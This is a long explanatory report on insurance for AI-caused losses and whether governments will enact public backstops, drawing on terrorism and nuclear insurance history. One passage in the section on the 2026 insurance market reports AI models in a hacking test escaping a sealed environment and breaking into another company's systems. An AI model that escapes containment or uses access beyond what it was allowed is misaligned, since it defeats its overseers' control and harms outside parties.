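# Public Backstops for AI Losses: Whether Governments Will Enact Them Before a Disaster, After One or Not at All

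## What a public backstop is, and how AI losses are insured today

A public backstop is a standing law under which government pays a defined share of extreme losses, above what private parties bear. Governments have passed such laws mostly for risks that insurers would not take on alone, such as terrorism and nuclear accidents. A backstop can work as reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover part of the losses they have promised to pay, or as an indemnity, a government promise to pay a company's legal liabilities. Either way, the law sets the private and public shares before the losses it covers occur.

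No country is known to have a public backstop for catastrophic losses from artificial intelligence. Whether any government will create one has become a more practical question since January 2026, when American insurers gained a standard way to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies.

### A worked example

Suppose a fault in a widely used AI model causes $50 billion of insured losses in one year. A backstop law needs a trigger, the event or amount of loss that activates it. In this example, an official must certify that an AI failure caused the losses, and the losses must exceed $10 billion. Insurers must cover that first $10 billion, called the retention, before the backstop pays. The government then pays 80 percent of the remaining $40 billion, or $32 billion. Insurers pay the other $8 billion, so they still have a reason to check claims after the government starts paying.

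The government then recovers what it paid out, a step called recoupment. For example, suppose the treasury must recover $12 billion through a 2 percent charge on commercial insurance premiums. If companies pay $300 billion in premiums a year, the charge raises $6 billion a year and ends after two years.

| Who pays | Before recoupment | After recoupment |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $18 billion | $18 billion |
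| Government | $32 billion | $20 billion |
| Buyers of commercial insurance | $0 | $12 billion |

Small changes to the terms can greatly change what government pays. With a retention of $30 billion, it would pay $16 billion instead of $32 billion. The backstop would amount to a loan to the insurance industry if the treasury had to recover every dollar, and to a subsidy if the treasury charged no premium and recovered nothing.

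### Shields, relief and rescues

In political debate, people often confuse backstops with other kinds of government help, such as liability shields. A liability shield bars lawsuits against a company or caps the damages it owes, without providing money for the victims. If a shield had capped claims at $10 billion in the example above, the company would have paid less and the people it harmed would have borne the other $40 billion in losses. A single statute can combine a shield with a backstop, so a bill that limits lawsuits may also provide a source of compensation.

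Ad hoc relief is public money that a legislature approves after a disaster, without having promised it or charged a premium for it beforehand. It may cost taxpayers as much as a backstop would. But insurers cannot count on it when deciding which policies to sell, and banks cannot count on it when deciding whether to lend to uninsured businesses.

A rescue of a failing company is different again, because it is meant to keep the company going. The government lends to the company or buys its shares, and the company's lenders, staff and customers are the first to benefit. An AI company that ran out of cash without having injured anyone could still ask for a rescue, but a backstop for AI losses would pay nothing.

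### One model, thousands of claims

The company that builds an AI model is its developer, and a company that uses the model in its business is a deployer. Most AI errors that have reached a court or an insurer involved one deployer and one mistake. For example, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline lost 812 Canadian dollars. Insurers can cover many claims of that kind because they can predict roughly how many they will receive.

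For example, suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of an AI error that costs $1 million. On average, the insurer pays 100 claims a year, or $100 million. If the errors are independent, the total varies little from year to year. Its standard deviation is about $10 million, so a $130 million year would be very rare.

Now suppose all 10,000 customers run the same model, and only a fault in that model can cause the loss. Claims still average $100 million a year, but they now come to $10 billion in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the other 99. To survive the bad year, the insurer needs $10 billion available every year. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting that capital at risk, the capital alone costs $500 million a year, five times the expected claims, and few customers would pay premiums that high.

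These are correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once from one cause, so spreading risk among them does not help. Real portfolios lie between the two extremes, but even a small correlation can greatly increase the insurer's risk. For *n* equal policies, each with variance σ² and with correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the total is *n*σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. With 10,000 policies, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation tenfold, from about $10 million to about $100 million. Adding more policies beyond that barely reduces the risk per policy.

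AI deployment has the features that produce this problem. Three model providers account for over 80 percent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how a badly calibrated AI vision system in a factory can pass an entire defective production run before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims. A fault in a general model could cause similar claims across unrelated companies, such as hospitals that receive the same wrong diagnosis or employers whose hiring tools share one bias.

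Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers cannot afford one AI provider's mistake turning into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Low limits on each policy protect insurers less than they seem to, because 2,000 policyholders with $25 million of cover each could together claim $50 billion. Reinsurance does not solve the problem either, since a reinsurer that takes on these policies from many insurers is exposed to the same risk through each of them.

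Insurers cover hurricanes, which also cause correlated losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why model failures are harder to insure. A storm comes from outside and has a name, a date and a severity based on physical measurements. A model update that starts producing wrong answers to one class of questions has no such measure of severity, and it reaches every company using the model at the same time. The paper compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no public product that covers losses accumulating across many clients in this way.

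The size of such an event is still a guess. For a comparison with ordinary software, Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost roughly $10 billion worldwide and that major IT disruptions like the 2024 CrowdStrike outage cost some tens of billions. Insurers paid only part of those totals. Deployers also use the same model for different tasks and with different human checks, so one fault need not harm them all. If a serious failure at a provider did not disrupt the insurance market, Leung and colleagues would take it as a sign that the correlation problem is smaller than it looks.

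### The insurance market in 2026

Most cover for AI losses today comes from policies that don't mention AI. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". A general liability, professional liability or cyber policy may cover an AI loss because it doesn't exclude AI, even though the insurer has charged nothing for the risk. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) was silent as of March 2026.

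When a policy neither names nor excludes AI, known as silent cover, it is uncertain whether it covers AI losses. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking ability got out of a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though they touched no customer data. A review of the incident, with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, advised them to check how their insurance policies define "user". If the term means an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover damage by a runaway agent.

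Insurers are now adding AI exclusions to policies that previously didn't mention AI. An exclusion is a clause that removes a named kind of loss from a policy. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability insurers build on. Its optional generative AI exclusions became available in January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to cover for products and completed work, which a builder relies on after finishing a job.

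The phrase "arising out of" is broad. A contractor who used AI for a single estimate could have a later claim on that project excluded (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Some insurers' exclusions are broader than ISO's. W. R. Berkley's wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant might lose its cover merely because the plaintiff's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint.

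The fullest account of this retreat is *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, sponsored the research. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurance groups that have filed for AI exclusions. State regulators had approved over 80 percent of requests by April, as *The Information* first reported. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

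Later figures are consistent with this. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, searched state filings up to July 31, 2026. It found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from zero in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. The search counted records state by state, so one national insurer can account for dozens.

A filing gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, but it is harder to tell how many policies contain one. AIG filed but said it had no current plans to use the wording. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (Jergler, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Insurers also have commercial reasons to hold back, because nearly every business uses AI somewhere and a policy that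 excludes it is hard to sell. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). Insurers are retreating from AI coverage, but the extent will only become clear as policies come up for renewal.

Specialist insurers fill part of the gap. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover per customer for AI errors and underperformance, and AIUC sells up to $50 million. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, pays when a model's measured accuracy falls below an agreed level. These products suit companies that can show an underwriter how they built and tested their systems. AXA XL's cover, for example, applies to businesses that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not to those that use a service such as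 ChatGPT. Trades Coverage found no replacement for contractors among products from state-licensed insurers.

Developers have larger policies and much larger exposures. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025, and CSIS still used that figure eleven months later. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to list even unlikely dangers, so the warning is weak evidence that such an incident is likely, but it is consistent with the limits that insurers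 offer.

Contracts pass much of the remaining risk to deployers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. The large developers make an exception for intellectual property claims, against which they indemnify customers, but the cap applies to claims for bodily injury, discrimination or fraud. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model can therefore have an insurance policy that excludes the loss and be able to recover very little from the developer.

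Private insurance could still grow a good deal. Trout and colleagues think that businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers pool data and agree on standards. They expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. For larger losses, they expect governments to provide most of the capacity, and they list backstops among the ideas to explore.

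Public backstops for AI losses are so far only proposals. CSIS recommends a layered American backstop that Congress would prepare now and introduce in stages. In March 2026 Chinese ministries issued guidelines that call for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI. This is the closest thing to a public scheme, but it does not commit the state to covering a defined share of extreme losses. The terrorism insurance programs in the United States and Britain cover some cyberattacks, which might include attacks that use AI, but they would not cover an accidental model failure.

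### Three forecasts

People who expect a backstop to follow a disaster point to terrorism insurance, since Britain's Pool Re and the American Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) both came after attacks drove insurers from the market. Others expect the AI industry to obtain one beforehand, as nuclear companies did with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A third group expects no legislature to enact one, either because AI insurance will develop unaided or because the politics will never favor it. All three forecasts concern a standing law to pay for losses, so a liability shield, a relief package or a rescue would not count as a backstop.

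## The view that a backstop comes after a disaster

This forecast describes a sequence of events that has happened at least twice, in Britain in 1992–93 and in the United States in 2001–02. A disaster costs insurers far more than they had thought possible. Reinsurers refuse to cover another loss of the same kind, and the insurers who depend on them add exclusions to their own policies. Property owners and builders then cannot get the insurance their lenders require, so they form a coalition and lobby the legislature, which passes a backstop to restore cover.

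On this view, few people have a reason to act before the disaster. Insurers are collecting premiums on policies whose full risk they haven't noticed, and lenders assume a standard policy covers everything. A legislator who proposed a backstop would spend time on a problem no constituent had complained about. The disaster changes all their incentives within a few months.

### The reinsurers leave

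Before September 2001, most American business policies covered terrorism without naming it, as they do AI today. Insurers thought the risk too low to price separately, according to *Terrorism Insurance* (2002), testimony from the General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress.

The September 11 attacks caused what was then the largest insured loss in history. Estimates during 2002 ranged from $40 billion to $70 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk* later put the loss at roughly $44 billion in 2014 dollars, which is consistent with the $60 billion in current dollars in the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026).

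Insurers could pay these claims, and they promised not to use their policies' exclusions for acts of war. GAO expected reinsurers to bear about two-thirds of the loss. But cover for future attacks became scarce.

Reinsurers could leave the market as soon as their contracts came up for renewal, because no regulator approves the terms of those contracts. *Terrorism Insurance*, a June 2002 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress (Woodall 2002), reports that about 70 percent of the contracts in force on September 11 were due to expire on January 1, 2002. An insurer whose reinsurance lapsed that day still owed full terrorism cover on every policy it had already sold.

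Insurers needed permission from state regulators to exclude terrorism from those policies. ISO, the organization that later drafted the AI exclusions of 2026, sent its proposed exclusion to every state in late 2001. The original version excluded all terrorism losses, whatever their size. Regulators thought this too broad and persuaded ISO to narrow it. The new version applied only if an attack caused more than $25 million of insured damage, killed or seriously injured at least 50 people, or involved nuclear, biological or chemical materials. The regulators' national association had calculated that 886 companies, about 44 percent of those selling commercial property and casualty insurance, would each be at risk of insolvency if they bore a $25 million loss alone.

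By February 22, 2002, 45 states had approved the exclusion, mainly to keep insurers solvent. Regulators meant the approvals to be temporary, and their association recommended that states withdraw them 15 days after the president signed a federal backstop.

The exclusions still left insurers exposed to many terrorism losses. Five states, including New York, California and Texas, had not approved them, and those states made up more than 35 percent of the commercial market. Nearly every state required workers' compensation insurers to pay for injuries at work whatever the cause, and about 30 states required property insurers to do the same for fires. Insurers also could not change a policy until it expired. GAO estimated that a year could pass between an insurer losing its reinsurance and its last policyholder losing terrorism cover. Policyholders therefore lost cover gradually through 2002,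 which made it easier for Congress to put off a decision.

### Lenders, builders and a coalition

Commercial lenders usually require a borrower to insure the mortgaged building against all risks. Once a policy excluded terrorism, a borrower could be in breach of its loan even if it made every payment on time.

GAO collected examples from companies that spoke on condition of anonymity. One owned more than a hundred buildings and had loans from over 30 lenders, all of whom demanded terrorism cover. It had been paying $1 million a year for $300 million of cover per property. For the next year, an insurer asked $5 million for the same amount with terrorism excluded. The only separate terrorism policy the company could find offered $75 million of cover for $1.125 million, which was less cover than the replacement cost of any building it owned. The company expected to be in technical default when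 its old policy ran out.

In another case, the lender to a large Midwestern mall bought a $100 million terrorism policy itself and demanded that the owners repay the $750,000 premium. The owners obtained a temporary court order against paying. A New York contractor said its bank would not finance a 30-story apartment building because the contractor could not buy terrorism cover at any price. Such a project would normally employ about 500 construction workers. GAO could not verify each account, but it found that different sources gave consistent reasons for the delays.

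In February 2002, trade associations and companies from real estate, construction, transportation, manufacturing, entertainment and retail formed the Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism, according to Insurance Journal's *Policyholders Launch Coalition to Seek Passage of Terrorism Insurance Plan* (2002). Insurers had led the campaign in the fall of 2001, and they looked like they were asking for a bailout. The coalition made a political difference because hotels, builders and mortgage bankers could present the same bill as a way to protect jobs.

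### Why Congress took 14 months

On October 15, 2001, about five weeks after the September 11 attacks, the White House proposed that the government pay 80 percent of the first $20 billion of insured losses from a future attack and 90 percent of losses above that. The program would end after three years. House Republicans thought the plan exposed taxpayers to too much risk, so the bill the House passed on November 29 treated federal payments as loans that the Treasury would recover from insurers and policyholders. *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, 2004) gives the fullest account of what followed the proposal.

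The House bill also restricted lawsuits by victims of terrorism. It banned punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, and capped lawyers' fees. Many Senate Democrats would not accept those limits, and the Senate adjourned on December 20 without passing a bill. Most of the reinsurance contracts expired twelve days later.

The economy did not stall in January, and the campaign lost momentum. Investors had already put about $25 billion of new capital into reinsurance, and banks kept lending, sometimes at slightly higher fees. The state exclusions had also weakened the most urgent argument for a law, that another attack might bankrupt insurers. Rodger Lawson, who led an insurers' trade group, had said that two things could force Congress to act: another attack that left most victims uninsured, or trouble insuring an event such as the Super Bowl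 or the Winter Olympics. Neither happened. Lawson also thought Congress might simply provide ad hoc relief for uninsured losses after the next attack.

The dispute over lawsuits caused most of the remaining delay. For years before the terrorism problem arose, business groups had sought limits on lawsuits with Republican support, while trial lawyers, who mostly supported Democrats, had opposed them. UNC's *Case Overview, Terrorsim Re-insurance*, part of a political science project on lobbying, describes how this dispute became part of the debate over the backstop. According to UNC's *Association of Trial Lawyers of America (ATLA) Advocate Summary*, the trial lawyers' association concentrated on friendly Democratic senators because it made little progress in the Republican House.

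In June 2002 President Bush's economic advisers said they would recommend a veto if the bill allowed punitive damages. Senator Mitch McConnell complained that businesses hit by terrorists would then be "attacked by the lawyers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Politics May Stall Aid for Terror-Hit Insurers*. Insurers cared much less about punitive damages than the politicians did. A spokeswoman for the American Insurance Association said insurers would welcome limits on them but would hate to lose the whole bill over the issue.

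The backstop itself had broad support. The Senate passed its version 84 to 14 on June 18, as Insurance Journal's *Disparities Between House, Senate Bills Hold Up Terrorism Backstop* (2002) reported. But that version had no recoupment and no ban on punitive damages, so negotiators had to reconcile two quite different bills. *Terrorism Insurance* (Woodall, 2002), a December comparison of the bills, dates the negotiators' tentative agreement to October 17. They finished the text in an all-night session after the November midterm elections.

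The compromise let victims seek punitive damages but barred the government from paying any part of them. House Republican leaders disliked it and had not taken part in the deal, according to the Coalition on Human Needs' *Congress Passes Long-Stalled Terrorism Insurance Legislation*. Bush persuaded them to pass it anyway. In the Senate, Phil Gramm of Texas voted against ending debate, arguing in the Congressional Record (2002) that the industry's retention was too low and that "the taxpayer is too exposed". The Senate approved the bill by 86 to 11 on November 19, and Bush signed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act on November 26.

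Congress meant the program to last three years. It has renewed TRIA several times, and the law now expires at the end of 2027, as Hermann notes in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*.

### How much construction had stopped

The public case for TRIA was that a lack of terrorism insurance had halted construction. In June 2002 the administration said $7 billion of commercial real estate activity had stopped or stalled. By October Bush was citing a figure of more than $15.5 billion for construction projects. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance* still repeats an estimate that the country lost 300,000 jobs in the 14 months before the law, and attributes it to the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

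The evidence behind these numbers was thin. The bill's supporters could not provide a list of the stalled projects when reporters asked for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terror Insurance Bill Backed by Bush Is Passed*. A spokeswoman for the Real Estate Roundtable said companies did not want to draw attention to their insurance problems. That is plausible, since GAO's sources had asked for anonymity for the same reason, but without a list nobody could check the total.

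Other evidence suggested there was less need for a backstop. PropertyCasualty360's *Loans Still Coming Despite Terror Risks* (2002) reported that a Federal Reserve survey found banks still lending on prominent buildings, though insurers replied that another attack would do severe damage while reinsurance was missing. Insurance brokers said terrorism premiums fell by 50 to 75 percent in the first nine months of 2002, before the law existed. Travis Plunkett of the Consumer Federation of America said Congress was bringing money to an accident when "the patient has gotten up and limped away".

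Later studies mostly agreed with the critics. In *Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, a Congressional Budget Office paper, Torregrosa (2005) found that TRIA made terrorism cover cheaper and easier to buy, and that more companies bought it. But the law had little measurable effect on office construction, construction jobs or construction loans from large banks. Torregrosa acknowledged that the recession of 2001 and the end of the 1990s investment boom make the effect hard to isolate.

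Brown and colleagues looked at share prices instead. If TRIA was going to rescue construction, real estate and banking, news that it would pass should have raised the shares of companies in those industries. They measured how each company's shares moved relative to the market around 13 events between October 2001 and November 2002, such as the White House proposal and the Senate votes. The effects were mostly negative. When the Senate passed the final bill and when Bush signed it, shares in insurers, property trusts, transportation companies and banks fell by statistically significant amounts over most of the periods tested. Construction shares did not move significantly at either point.

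The result makes sense for insurers, because TRIA cancelled their exclusions and required them to offer terrorism cover again. For the other industries, Brown and colleagues suggest that the law may have slowed the return of private reinsurance. They also suggest that investors had expected the government to be more generous after the next attack if it had no program. As the paper notes, share prices are an imperfect measure of a law's effect on the wider economy. A shipping terminal operator in New Jersey told the *Los Angeles Times* that it had gone ahead with new buildings because it assumed Congress would eventually act. If many companies thought the same, the expectation of a backstop kept some construction going, and the construction figures understate how much would have stopped without it.

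This weakens the case that the United States needed TRIA, but it does not much weaken the forecast. Congress acted on unverified accounts of harm because they came from many industries at once and the president repeated them. After an AI disaster, companies would probably not have to prove that AI adoption had stalled to get a hearing, but they would have to make the claim together and before the insurance market recovered. Terrorism insurance was recovering by the fall of 2002, and another year of argument over lawsuits might have left the coalition with little to complain about.

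### Britain's Pool Re

The British case followed the same steps with fewer interruptions. On April 10, 1992, the Irish Republican Army (IRA) set off a bomb outside the Baltic Exchange, a shipping market in the City of London, the capital's financial district. The bomb killed three people and wrecked offices across the district. At the time, ordinary commercial property policies in Great Britain covered bomb damage. In Northern Ireland, where bombings were far more frequent, the state had long compensated property owners directly.

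Later that year reinsurers told British insurers that they would exclude terrorism from contracts renewing on January 1, 1993. In November the Association of British Insurers announced that its members would stop covering terrorism damage to commercial property beyond a small amount. Owners of large buildings in London stood to lose cover that their leases and loans required. On December 21 the trade minister, Michael Heseltine, promised that the government would act as reinsurer of last resort.

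Insurers and officials spent the following months setting up Pool Re, a reinsurer that the insurers own jointly and the government promises to support if its money runs out. They had not finished when the IRA exploded a truck bomb in Bishopsgate, also in the City, on April 24, 1993. It killed one person, injured more than 40 and caused even greater damage. The short Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act became law on May 27. It mainly allowed ministers to use public funds to pay what they owed under the reinsurance agreement.

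| Step | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | April 10, 1992 | September 11, 2001 |
| Government's first public commitment | December 21, 1992 | October 15, 2001 |
| Main reinsurance renewal date | January 1, 1993 | January 1, 2002 |
| Backstop becomes law | May 27, 1993 | November 26, 2002 |
| Days from disaster to law | 412 | 441 |

The two laws took almost the same time to enact, but British companies had much more assurance while they waited. A British government with a majority in Parliament can promise a law and expect to pass it, so insurers could treat Heseltine's statement as nearly as good as a statute. President Bush made his proposal about five weeks after the attacks, much sooner than the British government acted, but he could not commit Congress to it. Britain also had no fight like the American one over punitive damages, which British courts seldom award.

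The second bomb, at Bishopsgate, may have helped the Act through Parliament, but it could not have prompted Heseltine's promise, which came four months earlier.

### What political scientists say about disasters

The idea of a policy window comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). To find out why government takes up some subjects and ignores others, Kingdon carried out 247 interviews in the late 1970s with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others who worked on American health and transportation policy. He concluded that a new law needs a problem that people recognize, a proposal that specialists have already worked out, and favorable politics. These usually develop separately, and a policy window is a short period when someone can bring them together. A disaster can open a window by making a problem impossible to ignore, and an election can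 open one by changing who holds power. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere or when no proposal is ready.

TRIA fits this account fairly well. The attacks created the problem. Proposals were available because the federal government had considered selling disaster reinsurance in the 1990s and American insurers could point to Pool Re. But the politics were unfavorable in December 2001, and by January the window had nearly closed. Congress passed the bill in the last weeks of the session, and only because of an election and a determined president. A disaster therefore gives supporters of a backstop a chance to enact one, but an unrelated dispute can still stop them.

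Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined why some disasters lead to new policy and others don't. It compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony to Congress. Birkland called these disasters focusing events, meaning events that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

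The size of the event was only part of the explanation. After earthquakes, an established group of scientists and engineers went to Congress with proposals for reducing future damage. No comparable group formed around hurricanes, and the discussion in Congress stayed mostly on relief. The coalition of 2002 pushed for insurance much as Birkland's earthquake engineers had pushed for their proposals. An AI disaster that harmed many people but left no organized group wanting insurance would be more like a hurricane, and Congress might only vote money for the victims.

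Voters may also give politicians a reason to wait. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 for more than 3,000 American counties. After allowing for each county's disaster damage and usual voting pattern, they found that relief spending in a county won votes there for the president's party, while spending on preparedness had no detectable effect.

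Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage. During the period they studied, the federal government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and only about $200 million a year on preparedness. This is the pattern to expect if voters reward only relief. But presidents may steer relief toward places they hope to win, so electoral prospects could explain some of the link between relief and votes.

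Healy and Malhotra's study, often cited to explain why governments wait for a disaster, is less useful for explaining why they then pass a backstop. A backstop passed after a disaster covers only future losses, so it pays nothing to that disaster's victims. TRIA paid none of the claims from September 11. Voters would see such a backstop more as preparedness than as relief, so the study's results suggest that politicians gain little from passing one even after a disaster. The pressure for TRIA came mainly from organized businesses, whose influence on Congress does not depend on whether ordinary voters notice a reinsurance program.

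A backstop also differs from preparedness in its cost. A government has to pay for levees and emergency supplies immediately, while TRIA charged no premium and would cost the Treasury very little unless an attack occurred. A legislature may therefore have less to lose by passing a backstop in advance than the study implies, and an industry that wants one badly enough might persuade it to do so.

### The disaster or the loss of cover?

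One objection to this forecast is that governments created TRIA and Pool Re because terrorism coverage was withdrawn, and that the disasters mattered only because they caused the withdrawal. The two attacks on the World Trade Center support this. A truck bomb under the towers killed six people in February 1993. Insurers and reinsurers paid the claims and kept covering terrorism at no extra charge, and Congress did not create a backstop. The 2001 attack caused a much larger loss, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress passed TRIA.

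After September 11, the government acted sooner for airlines, which faced losing cover within days, than for property owners, whose cover ran out gradually over a year. Within a week of the attacks, the airlines' insurers gave seven days' notice that they would cut cover for damage on the ground from hijacked planes. Airlines could not fly without that cover. On September 22, Bush signed a law that let the government insure domestic flights and gave the airlines a rescue package worth $15 billion. Property owners waited 14 months for government help.

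In Britain, too, the government made its promise eight months after the bombing but only days before the reinsurance contracts expired, so the expiry explains the timing much better than the bombing does.

Losing private cover is not enough by itself to produce a federal backstop, however. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994 cost insurers about $20 billion and $17 billion. Insurers raised prices and pulled back in Florida and California, and the industry asked for federal help, much as it later did after September 11. The Clinton administration proposed auctioning federal reinsurance for the largest catastrophes, but Congress never adopted the plan. Florida, Hawaii and California set up their own insurance programs, new capital came into the industry, and private cover gradually returned. Specialist firms also built computer models of storms and earthquakes, which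 helped insurers set prices more accurately.

Terrorism was harder to model, because attackers choose their targets and try to avoid defenses. That made it easier for insurers to argue that the market would not recover on its own. AI failures may be closer to terrorism, since past losses are little help in predicting those from a model released last month. But insurers can test a model before they cover it, which they cannot do with a terrorist group. Whether the private market recovers quickly after an AI disaster may depend on how much insurers trust those tests.

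The AI exclusions of 2026 partly test the objection. Insurers have filed them in nearly every state although no AI catastrophe has occurred, and no legislature has passed a backstop in response. If losing cover were enough to produce a backstop, legislatures might have started moving toward one by now. But the test is weak, because insurers are still deciding whether to use the exclusions and few lenders require borrowers to carry AI insurance. Far fewer companies are held up by a lack of insurance than in early 2002.

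The evidence suggests that the disaster and the loss of cover contributed in different ways. The disaster drove out reinsurers all at once, which rarely happens when insurers only grow nervous about a risk. It also gave legislators a reason to spend time on an obscure financial problem. The loss of cover then created a group of businesses that wanted a backstop rather than relief or a rescue. After an AI disaster, pressure on government to act would therefore probably be strongest around the next major reinsurance renewal date, often January 1, rather than in the first weeks of public alarm.

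### The same chain after an AI disaster

Trout and colleagues describe how this could happen with AI. After a catastrophe, insurers who had not prepared would rush to add exclusions, and AI cover would become very expensive or disappear. Purchasing departments would refuse to approve uninsured AI systems, and adoption would stall or reverse. They suggest that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off such a slowdown. They cite the halted construction projects of 2001 and 2002 as a precedent. Later researchers could find little of the damage attributed to those halts, so the larger figure is better read as a worst case than as a prediction.

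Purchasing departments would have to require AI insurance, as mortgage lenders required full insurance in 2002. The lenders had done so for years before the attacks, so the problem arose automatically when the exclusions took effect. Few contracts require AI insurance today. After a disaster, hospitals, banks and government agencies could start to demand it from their suppliers, but they could also accept the risk or ask for a technical audit instead. Without a firm requirement, a company that lost its AI cover could keep operating and would have less reason to join a coalition.

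The AI exclusions that insurers are now adding could also prevent this chain of events. Reinsurers withdrew in 2001 because they had just taken on tens of billions of dollars of losses under policies that did not mention terrorism. In March 2026 most cover for AI losses still came from policies that did not mention AI, so a disaster soon could surprise reinsurers in the same way. If insurers spend the next few years excluding AI from their policies, a later disaster of the same size would cost them far less, and reinsurers would have no sudden loss to make them withdraw. The victims and the companies that used the model would bear the damage instead. They would want money for losses they had already suffered, which a backstop for future losses would not provide. Something similar happened in the 2020 pandemic, when most business policies already excluded the loss and Congress passed relief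 but no backstop.

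## The view that industry obtains a backstop before any disaster

The American nuclear industry got its backstop in 1957, when it had barely begun to build reactors, whereas property owners got their terrorism backstop after an attack. Congress wanted private companies to make electricity from atomic energy, but the companies said they would not run reactors without protection from accident claims, and insurers could offer only part of the cover the companies wanted. President Eisenhower signed the resulting law, the Price-Anderson Act, about two years before the first large private reactor started up.

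People who expect the AI industry to get a backstop before any disaster think companies can move a government as effectively by refusing to proceed without one as a disaster could. A legislature that wants a technology quickly loses something with each month of delay, while a promise to pay for an accident that may never happen adds almost nothing to this year's budget. But officials have to believe that a company would really hold back, and that depends on what it would risk by going ahead uninsured.

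Suppose a manufacturer with $10 billion of other business could earn $200 million from a hazardous new product, with a 3 percent chance of an accident big enough to bankrupt the company. Its expected loss is about $300 million, so it would do better to stay out. A start-up whose only asset is the same product faces the same risk of an accident but can lose only $200 million, so its expected loss is $6 million. It would go ahead, and officials would have little reason to believe a threat to stop without a backstop.

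### A government that wanted private reactors

Until 1954 the federal government owned all the country's reactors and insured itself. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also had the job of promoting the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975. The NRC's *The Structure of Atomic Regulation*, from a 1984 history by George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker, gives the fullest account of what followed the 1954 act.

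At congressional hearings in 1954, Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, said that an accident could cost more than the assets of any contractor or insurer, and asked the government to cover what insurers could not. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act that year without doing so, because private reactors were still years from operating. The act even required companies that leased nuclear fuel from the government to free the government from liability for accidents.

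Both parties wanted nuclear reactors soon. The Eisenhower administration thought private companies would build them fastest. Many Democrats wanted the government to build some as well, because they feared that Britain and the Soviet Union were pulling ahead. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee called the competition "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat".

### How a worry became a threat

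At first companies disagreed about how much the missing insurance mattered. In 1955 Hudson Searing, president of the New York utility Consolidated Edison, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the company was large enough to start a reactor without federal help. He expected insurers to find a solution before the reactor began running. When the Atomic Energy Commission asked other companies later that year, General Electric wanted a law promptly, but Westinghouse and Detroit Edison were willing to wait for further study.

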